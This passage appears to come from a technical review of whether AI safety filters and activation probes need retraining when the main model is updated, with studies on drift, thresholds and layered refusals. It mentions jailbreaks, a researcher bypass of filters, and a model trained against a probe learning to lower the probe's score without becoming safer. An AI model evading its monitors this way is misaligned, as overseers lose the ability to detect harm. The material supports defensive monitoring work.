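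A successor may also come with a search tool, so the filter reads retrieved documents along with the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on the same answers with and without five Wikipedia passages in the user's message. On average, the filters changed their verdict on 8.4% of the answers. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and in 64% of them a correct verdict had become a wrong one.

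Visible reasoning and tool calls are a bigger departure from chat. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that existing filters can guard reasoning models because the input and output formats are similar, but that filters that only classify are limited on the reasoning itself. A reasoning trace might name the ingredients of a poison before the model decides to refuse, and a filter trained on finished answers hasn't learned to label that. Some developers now build filters for reasoning and tool use. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that scores reasoning traces as well as requests and answers, and *UniGuard* (2026) includes in its comparisons a filter designed for risks that emerge over many steps of tool use. These filters suggest that developers expect chat filters to struggle there, but they don't show how much accuracy a chat filter would lose.

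### A self-harm detector moved from Reddit to chatbots

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) describe a much larger mismatch. They trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, taking positive examples from a forum about suicide and negative ones from a forum for teenagers. They then ran it on 20,000 entries from an internal log of prompts and model answers. Five annotators had labelled the log, and the researchers kept only entries on which all five agreed.

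The detector did far worse on the log, and Zhang and Ren proposed two reasons: machine-written text might differ from human text, and chatbots cover a far wider range of subjects than two forums do. They count five experiments but don't number them. The five are probably the trial on deployment data, a test on paraphrased posts, a check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, and two retrained detectors.

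| | Original, Reddit posts | Original, chatbot log | Retrained with three classes, log | Retrained with two classes, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% | 75.2% |

According to the abstract, false refusals made performance in deployment almost unusable. False alarms rose from about 2% of flags to about 70%, but the false positive rate fell. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries concerned self-harm, compared with about half of the Reddit test posts, and precision drops when harm is that rare. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, its precision on the log would have been about 20%, lower than the 30% it achieved. The more serious problem was lost recall, as the detector caught only 32 of the 89 self-harm entries.

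To test the first hypothesis, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed. An automatic measure rated more than 98% of the paraphrases as close in meaning to the originals, but one published example casts some doubt on that measure. The paraphrase leaves out the writer's statement that they feel alone, and the detector no longer flags the post, yet the pair scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity. Some of the lost recall therefore probably came from missing content rather than machine style.

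Annotators picked out the original detector's false alarms on the log by hand, and both retrained detectors learned from these examples. One detector treated them as a third class alongside the two kinds of Reddit post, while the other used them in place of the teenagers' posts. Misses fell from 57 to 6 with three classes and to 4 with two. False alarms fell from 74 to 18 with three classes and to 28 with two.

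The large improvement in recall is surprising, since all the new examples were harmless. Perhaps the original detector had mostly learned to tell two forums apart. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Zhang and Ren do not say whether they kept the log entries used for training separate from those used for testing. The remedies also cannot show which hypothesis matters more, because the log differs from Reddit both in its subjects and in who or what wrote the text.

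The study measures the gap between training data and deployment. It does not follow the detector over time, and the detector had not been used with an earlier main model. A chatbot's answers would resemble its successor's much more closely than Reddit text does, so a filter trained on them would probably lose less performance.

### More refusals and more capable answers

The main model's refusal rate determines how many harmful exchanges are left for the filter to catch. Suppose the invented service switches to a successor that refuses 98% of the 2,000 daily harmful requests instead of 95%. Harmful exchanges fall from 100 to 40. The unchanged filter catches 36 of them, misses 4, and still wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision falls from about 8% to about 3.5%. Staff who review the flags now read 28 false alarms for every real catch, up from 11. An operator that tracked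 only precision might retrain the filter, even though it is as accurate as before and fewer harmful answers get through.

This assumes that the remaining 40 harmful exchanges resemble the original 100, and they may not. A better-trained model probably learns to refuse the blatant requests first, which are also the easiest for the filter to catch. If the filter used to catch 57 of the 60 exchanges that disappeared, it was catching only 33 of the 40 that remain, a recall of about 83%. The filter would seem to have lost recall even if the new model wrote exactly like the old one.

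Some filters also wrongly flag refusals. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had Llama Guard 3 classify blank answers to a set of requests. A blank answer is harmless whatever the request, but the filter's average probability of "safe" was 63% after harmless requests and only 16% after harmful ones, so it was largely classifying the request. A written refusal provides more information than a blank answer, but a filter that relies this heavily on the request could raise more false alarms as the main model refuses more.

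Each miss can also do more harm if the new model is more capable. If its harmful answers were three times as useful to an attacker, its 4 daily misses would do as much damage as 12 of the old model's, which had only 10 a day. The operator might then want a lower threshold even though the filter hasn't drifted. This problem can be hard to see in test results. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. When that comparison answer comes from a stronger model, the same number of successful jailbreaks can mean more harm.

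### One filter, several main models

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested nine filters on answers that ten older open models gave to jailbreak attempts. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 91.2% on answers from a model called Starling and 60.0% on answers from Llama 2. The F1 of the stricter version of Aegis-Guard ranged from 31.2% to 89.3%. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 answers.

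Part of that spread may be prior shift. Eight of the nine filters had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, which is notorious for refusing requests, so probably few of its answers were harmful. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.90 when half the answers are harmful and 0.64 when a tenth are.

However, prior shift cannot explain why some filters did much better than others on the same Llama 2 answers. WildGuard and one of the HarmBench classifiers both scored 80.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that filters generalise better when they are trained on answers from many models, as these two were, whereas Aegis-Guard was trained on answers from one model. Training on answers from the main model's family does not seem to be enough, because the Llama Guard filters were trained on answers from Llama models and two of the three still scored only 44.4% and 60.0% on Llama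 2.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four filters with human labels on answers from four newer open models. It uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, which removes the effect of prior shift and means that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

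Those figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals that any filter gets right. The results are more relevant to the second stage of a cascade, where the text is pre-selected in the same way. A second stage that works well for one main model might be little better than chance for the next.

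How hard a main model is to guard depends on the filter. When She and colleagues added retrieved documents, Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from Gemma-7B, while a filter based on GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on Gemma-7B's answers. These results measure consistency, not accuracy, but they suggest that an operator can't rely on someone else's test of a different filter.

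Cunningham and colleagues give the main argument on the other side. Their exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4 and the older pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, but they argue that this difference had little effect because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. They base this on the original Constitutional Classifiers paper, and their own comparison cannot test it, since the filter and the main model changed together. The claim may still be right for two models from the same developer, whose answers are probably more alike than those of Llama and Gemma. It is also compatible with the other results, because the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of main model even if a given filter's recall varies between models.

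### Retraining, recalibration or neither

None of these studies retrained a filter on a successor model's answers and measured the gain. Zhang and Ren show that retraining can repair a large mismatch, but the mismatch was with Reddit rather than an earlier main model.

Recalibration did little in the tests across models. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a filter's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Llama Guard 3's calibration error, averaged over the ten models, fell only from 27.8% to 25.8%. They had chosen the constant using a separate set of requests, and choosing it using labelled answers from each model might have worked better. Even then, F1 could not have risen, because temperature scaling does not change which answers are scored as more likely harmful than not.

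Moving the threshold can help when a filter's scores have all shifted in one direction. This may have happened to the HarmBench classifier on stories, where misses rose but false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. Moving the threshold cannot help when the filter no longer ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a filter called JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. No threshold would make JailJudge useful on those answers, so the operator would have to retrain or replace it.

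In other cases the filter needs no repair. WildGuard performed as well on news reports as on the original answers, so if a new main model's answers differed from the old model's only in being written as news reports, the operator would have no reason to change the filter.

An operator can find out which case applies by labelling a sample of the successor's answers before launch, but the sample has to be large. With 50 harmful answers, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 400, the margin is about 3 points. A safer main model makes its filter harder to test because it produces fewer harmful answers. Getting 400 harmful answers from a successor that refuses 98% of harmful requests would take about 20,000 such requests, compared with 8,000 for the model it replaces.

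## Must a filter that reads the model's internals be retrained after every update?

Updating the main model changes the activations it produces for the same text, so a probe may score that text differently. Some researchers conclude that operators must retrain a probe after every update, but tests on real successor models suggest that many probes still rank harmful text above harmless text as well as before, although their thresholds for flagging text often stop working.

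### How a change in activations changes the score

Before a linear probe turns its score into a probability, the score is $s = w \cdot z + b$, with learned weights $w$ and $b$. If an update moves the activation vector $z$ by some vector $\delta$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the movement and $w$. Only the part of the movement that lies along $w$ matters. If the activations move at right angles to $w$, the cosine is zero and the score stays the same, however far they move.

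For example, suppose a probe with two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, and $b = -3$ flags any score above zero. A text with activations $(2, 1)$ scores 2. If an update moves the activations to $(3, -1)$, a distance of about 2.2, the score is still 2. If the update instead moves them a distance of only 1 in the direction opposite to $w$, the score falls to about −0.2 and the probe no longer flags the text.

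In a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, changes along 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the filter's score. The size of a change in the model's representations is therefore a poor guide to how much it damages the filter.

### Why operators accept a filter tied to one model

Operators use probes mainly because they are cheap. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. Much of the filter's work is duplicated, since both models process the same prompt.

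The researchers trained several filters that need less computation on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. One was a probe that scores each token, keeps a running average weighted towards recent tokens, and uses the highest value of that average. This prevents a long prompt from diluting a harmful passage, which was the weakness of the mean-pooled Gemini probe. The probe adds roughly 0.1% to the main model's computation. It performed better than a separate classifier that adds 2%, but not as well as one that adds 9%.

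Another design shares all of the main model's layers except the last. The researchers retrained a copy of the final layer as a classifier and left the main model unchanged. This adds about 4% to the computation, and it performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25%. These percentages are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential.

Filters that use little compute are especially useful as the first stage of a cascade. If the probe passes 5% of harmless traffic to a second filter that uses as much compute as the main model, the two filters together use $0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\%$, or about 5%, of the main model's compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such cascades could reduce the compute used for filtering more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on their test set. The people who wrote the attacks in that set were not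 trying to fool these filters, so the result may be too optimistic.

The probe and the retrained final layer both take their input from the main model's layers. An update to those layers can therefore make either one less accurate, although the post does not measure this effect.

### The case for retraining every time

Sahoo and colleagues argue that retraining should be mandatory with every model update. They base this on the simulated update that left a toxicity classifier confident but little better than guessing. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe. Its inputs were vectors of length 1 that small Qwen models had computed for 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news sites. To simulate the update, the researchers added random noise to the test vectors and scaled them back to length 1.

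AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 at a noise level of 0.028. Noise below 0.01 had little effect, but above 0.02 the classifier performed close to chance.

The paper equates noise of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the vectors. If that were right, almost any update would ruin a probe. However, the formula in the appendix adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate, and the vectors have 896 coordinates. The typical length of the noise is therefore

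$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31°. A single step of length 0.02 in one direction would give the stated 1°. The classifier collapsed between 0.01 and 0.02, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to turns of about 17° to 31°.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the formulas. They simulated a drift that moves every vector by the same step in the same direction, and AUC again fell to about chance. But an identical step changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 does disturb the ranking, but the effect should be minor for steps this small. Such a drift could easily ruin a threshold, but it should hardly change AUC.

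The authors warn in the appendix that their simulated drift may not resemble the drift that real updates cause, and they list the size of that drift among the critical unknowns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary update makes a classifier fail.

### What happened with real successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on eight real successors to four base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each base model had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model.

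He trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" He tested each probe on types of prompt that he had left out of its training data, first on the base model and then, unchanged, on the successors. He also trained a new probe on each successor for comparison.

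To measure how far the representation had changed, he drew a line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model's activations. The table gives the angle between the base model's line and the successor's, along with the AUC of each probe.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
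| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
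| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The successors' representations had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The margins of error allow a loss of up to about 0.045, so the agreement across models is stronger evidence than any single result.

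Retraining still helped, with new probes beating the old ones by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest. An operator that kept the old probe would have seen little or no drop in performance, but would have missed an improvement that the successor made possible.

The higher AUCs of the new probes also cast doubt on the finding by Sahoo and colleagues that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. Sahoo and colleagues compared a small base model with a larger instruction-tuned one, so the size difference may have affected the result. Tsatsos compared each base model with its own successors, and safe and unsafe prompts were slightly easier to separate in all eight successors.

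### Why a rotation can spare a probe that noise ruins

Real distillation seems to move activations about as far as the simulated noise did, so the size of the movement does not explain why the two studies disagree. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the distilled models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base models' activations for the same prompts, or angles of about 16° to 38°. The comparison is rough because a few very large coordinates can dominate these figures.

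An update's effect on how the filter ranks texts depends on how much the change in score varies from one text to another. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 1 and a harmless one scores −1. If an update lowers both scores by 2, they become −1 and −3, and the harmful prompt still ranks higher. If the update instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each score, the harmless prompt ranks higher 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, this rises to 44%, close to the 50% expected from random ranking.

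An updated model applies the same computation to every text, so a real update doesn't change each text's activations independently. Texts that the model represented similarly before will often still be close together. If the update only rotates the activations, it preserves all the distances between them. The harmful and harmless groups stay as far apart as they were, and only the direction between them changes.

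The old probe then separates the two groups less well because it still measures along the old direction. If the groups are round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle $\theta$, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between their average scores. A 30° turn leaves 87% of that distance. If a new probe would have an AUC of 0.93, the old one would have about 0.90, so even a large rotation can reduce the AUC only slightly.

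In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to $w$, where it could not affect the scores. He calls this pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently in the chat models.

He also tested whether distillation had disturbed the representation of harm in particular by building 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These turned by similar amounts, so the whole representation seems to have moved.

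### How far the good news extends

Each successor in this test had the same architecture as its base model and split text into the same tokens. The probes read only prompts, so the results may not apply to a filter that scores answers. Tsatsos also entered the prompts as plain text, without the markers that normally separate user and assistant messages, so the chat models were not running as they would in a real service.

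The probes were not very good filters to begin with. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. A classifier given only the prompt's characters had an AUC of 0.64 on this benchmark, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The probes were therefore probably detecting alarming language, at least partly. That may be one reason they transferred so well, since updating a model does not change the words of a prompt.

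The position at which a probe reads the activations also seems to matter. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes between six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes classified German texts as written by a human or an AI, statements as true or false, and hotel reviews as genuine or fake; none detected harm. He measured the distance between the two classes' scores in units of their spread.

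When the authorship probes read the activations at the text itself, the average loss was never more than 0.15 units. When they read the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9 units. For example, a loss of 1 unit would lower an AUC of 0.96 to about 0.85. Many of the probes at the text were already perfect or nearly perfect, which could hide small losses, but the largest loss on the harder short messages was only 0.16 units.

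Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model uses its representations when it forms an answer. If the same is true of harm, a probe that reads the user's words should lose less accuracy after an update than one that reads the last position before the answer. In four of the six model families, new probes at that position also did worse after post-training than probes on the base model for at least one set of texts, so retraining would not always restore the old accuracy.

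His test was easier on the probes than a real update would be, because he rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads before applying a probe. This rescaling removes any overall shift, and an operator that leaves its filter untouched would not do it.

### Light updates, heavier fine-tunes and new architectures

Some updates barely change the activations. A common example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models and tested them after twelve kinds of update, making 2,520 comparisons across different layers, subjects and training samples. Quantisation lowered the median AUC by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and only 1.9% of the quantised cases lost 0.05 or more.

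Additional training can also leave a model almost unchanged. Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from his four base models using only reinforcement learning. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left them out of the main study because testing a probe on a model that has hardly changed doesn't show whether the probe still works after a larger change.

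Fine-tuning did much more damage in Duan's tests. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after updates with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The figure was 54% with QLoRA, which applies the same method to a quantised model. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases, AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

Losses depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, including quantisation, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for general harmfulness and 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Quantisation caused almost none of these losses, so about half of the harmfulness probes must have lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented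 the distinction, but in a different direction.

These results look much worse than those for the eight real successors, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights than distillation. The choice of layer is probably one reason. Tsatsos picked the layer where a simple classifier best separated the training prompts, while Duan counted results from six fixed layers, including some that an operator might never use. Duan's probes also read the last token of a prompt in chat format, close to the position where Laubrock found large losses. That can't be the whole explanation, because Duan found similar or larger drops when probes read the model's responses. The fine-tuning data may matter too.

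An operator therefore can't tell from the amount of training whether a fine-tune has damaged a probe, and the only safe way to find out is to test that probe. A developer can also cause a much larger change deliberately by training the main model against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that probes refitted after such training had turned by up to about 90°.

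Gradual changes during a single training run may be less likely to break a filter. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on earlier versions of a model still worked on later ones. The probes predicted whether the model would solve a task, so this is only indirect evidence about safety filters.

A probe's old weights usually cannot be applied to a model with a new architecture. Llama-3.1-8B has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-14B has vectors of 5,120, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Even if the lengths match, nothing in training makes two separately trained models use the same coordinate for the same thing. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic on directions that detect models with hidden backdoors. Those directions worked across models fine-tuned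 from the same base model, but not across different base models.

The operator then has to train a new probe or translate between the two models. One translation method describes each text by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference texts. With 500 reference texts, every model produces 500 similarities, whatever the length of its activation vectors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUC of 0.948, against 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer in the opposite direction was near chance. The data came from a general-knowledge benchmark, so an operator would still need to test such a probe on harmful text before relying on it.

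### Why a stable AUC does not guarantee a stable threshold

Most of these studies judge a probe by its AUC, which measures only how it ranks texts. A deployed filter also has a fixed threshold, and an update can move scores across that threshold without changing their order.

Suppose that the invented service used a probe with the same error rates as its current filter, and that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges each followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what would happen each day if an update raised or lowered every score by 1 and the operator kept the old threshold.

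| | Before the update | All scores up by 1 | All scores down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 90% | 99% | 61% |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 1 | 39 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 1,000 | 18,300 | 22 |

Real updates produce shifts like these. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with a published successor. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would have classed none of the 18 probes as stale.

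Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons. The other nine comparisons involved different kinds of update and a different prompt format, so the study doesn't show which of these made the thresholds more stable.

The average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores after an update mostly explain the new false positive rate. Using only these two values, Shire and Kim reproduced the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons. This worked less often when the rate had changed substantially, in 17 of 22 cases. An update can leave the average unchanged and still increase false positives by spreading the scores out, so that more of them land above the threshold.

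The same problem appears in the successors whose AUC held steady. Tsatsos found that the old probes, at the same threshold, flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. An operator that looked only at AUC would have approved the update and then blocked many more harmless requests.

A small fall in AUC can also hide a large fall in recall, especially for a good filter. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if the invented service's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.990, recall would fall from 90% to 58%, even if the operator reset the threshold to hold the false positive rate at 0.1%. Duan's harmfulness probes showed this pattern, with a median AUC loss of only 0.024 but a median recall loss of 10 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%.

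When an update shifts the scores but keeps their order, the operator can move the threshold and leave $w$ alone, though that is not always enough. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested old probes on models fine-tuned on a few examples. AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, but at the old threshold the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts passed was only 0.602, where guessing gives 0.5. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts raised this average to 0.713. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible thresholds would have given about 0.74 to 0.87. An operator can use harmless prompts to estimate how many false alarms a threshold will cause, but not how far the scores of harmful prompts have moved.

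## Why may the main model need retraining as well as the filter?

The main model is also a safety layer. In the invented service it refuses 95% of harmful requests, so the filter handles only the remaining 5%. The model learned to refuse from a fixed set of examples that reflected the policy of the time, so its refusals can go out of date for the same reasons a filter can. Jailbreaks are attacks on those refusals. If both layers have drifted, retraining only the filter leaves the model's refusals out of date.

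### What each repair achieves

Suppose a new kind of jailbreak spreads among the service's users. The main model now refuses only 60% of the 2,000 harmful requests a day, and the filter's recall falls from 90% to 66%, as it did when 30 of the 100 harmful exchanges changed form. If the model refuses a share $a$ of harmful requests and the filter has recall $r$, the number of harmful answers that reach users each day is

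$$2000 \times (1-a)(1-r).$$

| | Model refuses | Filter's recall | Harmful answers written | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 95% | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| After the shift | 60% | 66% | 800 | 272 |
| Only the filter restored | 60% | 90% | 800 | 80 |
| Only the model restored | 95% | 66% | 100 | 34 |
| Both restored | 95% | 90% | 100 | 10 |

The model now answers 40% of harmful requests instead of 5%, or eight times as many. The filter misses 34% of harmful answers instead of 10%, or 3.4 times as many. Because the two factors multiply, about 27 times as many harmful answers get through. Restoring the model helps more than restoring the filter here, but only because the model got worse by a larger factor.

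The operator could try to make up for the weaker model with a stricter filter. To bring the number of misses back to 10 when there are 800 harmful answers, the filter would need a recall of 98.75%. If its scores follow the same bell curves as before, lowering the restored filter's threshold could achieve that, but would raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.7%. The service would then wrongly flag nearly 17,000 harmless exchanges a day instead of 1,000.

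### When both layers miss the same requests

The figure of 34 assumes that the filter's recall stays at 66% after the model is retrained. It may not, because recall depends on which 700 of the 800 harmful answers retraining removes. If they include all 272 that the filter misses, nothing harmful reaches users, but if they include all 528 that it catches, the remaining 100 all get through.

Shared training data makes the worse outcomes more likely. Suppose that 600 of the 800 answers respond to familiar kinds of attack and 200 respond to a new kind. The filter catches 80% of the first group and 24% of the second, which gives the overall recall of 66%. The operator then retrains the model on the same attacks used to retrain the filter, which include few examples of the new kind. Answers to familiar attacks fall from 600 to 20, but answers to the new kind fall only from 200 to 80. The model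 is back to refusing 95% of harmful requests, yet the filter catches only about 35 of the remaining 100 answers. About 65 reach users, nearly twice as many as the simple calculation predicts.

Filters are often built from models related to the ones they guard. Sharma, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned theirs from Claude models and trained them partly on new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known ones. They still expect the classifiers and the main model to catch attacks that the other misses, and their results give some support for this. On held-out jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, the system refused 14% without classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The test may overstate how well the classifiers work if its attacks resembled the training attacks more closely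 than new attacks by real attackers would.

### When the layers enforce different policies

A policy change can leave the model and the filter trained on different rules. Suppose the hypothetical service gets 3,000 requests a day for lock-picking instructions, which the operator has just forbidden. If the operator retrains only the filter, the model still writes all 3,000 answers, and a filter with 90% recall lets 300 through. If the operator retrains only the model, and it learns to refuse 95% of these requests, the remaining 150 answers get through because the filter still classifies them as harmless. Retraining both would reduce the number that get through to 15.

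Updating only one layer works less well for relaxing a rule than for tightening one, because a user gets an answer only if neither layer stops it. If the operator later allows lock-picking again but updates only the filter, the model still refuses 95% of the requests, and users hardly notice the new policy. If it updates only the model, the filter blocks 90% of the model's new answers.

Some mismatches are deliberate, however. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. They share the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that restrict its use for cybersecurity and biology. The model has to do this work for the partners, so the filters block it for everyone else. If Anthropic trained the restrictions into the model, it would need a separate model for the partners.

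### What blocking cannot repair

A filter can only block a bad answer, not improve it, and in some conversations giving no answer is also harmful. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. A stricter filter could have blocked the poor answers, but it would have left a person in distress without a reply. Anthropic instead dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and planned to address it when training future models.

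An operator can also send blocked requests to a second model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so that the user still gets an answer. This works well when the concern is that the first model is too capable, because a less capable model can safely answer instead. It helps less when the first model handles a subject badly, unless the second model handles it better.

### The case for changing only the filter

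The main argument against retraining both is that a separate filter lets the operator update it without changing the main model. Retraining the main model usually costs much more, because it is larger and the operator must check everything it does, including its coding, factual accuracy and tone. A new external classifier can make mistakes about what to block, but it doesn't affect the main model's abilities, such as mathematics. Running a filter can also require little extra computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for its newer cascade.

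A new main model may not refuse harmful requests more reliably than the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Instructions in the system prompt improved its responses. The result shows that refusals can get worse as other abilities improve, although this was a new model rather than one retrained to repair refusals.

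Anthropic's other changes in 2026 mostly fit the argument for separate filters. The day after Fable 5's release, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would make its safeguard against the development of rival models visible to users. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers for new threats.

A more serious case followed when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but with more false alarms on routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic regarded identifying these vulnerabilities as routine defensive work that many weaker models could also do, so it had little reason to retrain the main model.

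Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the filter. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the less capable model. Changing the filter was enough because the main model could already answer the questions and did not refuse them.

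With Fable 5.1, the model and one of its filters changed together. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5 but updated those for cybersecurity. It chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, so a miss could do more harm, whether or not the old filter would have missed more. Anthropic still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

These cases all come from one company and do not show how much harm a joint update would have prevented. But they suggest that an operator can reasonably make quick repairs to the filter or system prompt first and leave deeper faults to the next main model. In the worked example, a quick filter repair would reduce harmful answers from 272 a day to 80. Whether the operator can wait for a new model to remove another 70 depends on what those answers contain.

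### Using a probe to retrain the main model

An operator that retrains the main model needs a signal that identifies bad answers. A probe can provide one, since it already scores the model's activations for harm. But the model may learn to lower the probe's score without becoming less harmful, which would leave the operator with an unsafe model and a useless filter.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this on two models that readily answered harmful requests, one from Mistral and a Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand by editing its activations' refusal direction. At each training step, the model answered a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and a probe scored every token of its answers. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, with positive values meaning harmful, training minimised

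$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,1+s_t) + \beta K.$$

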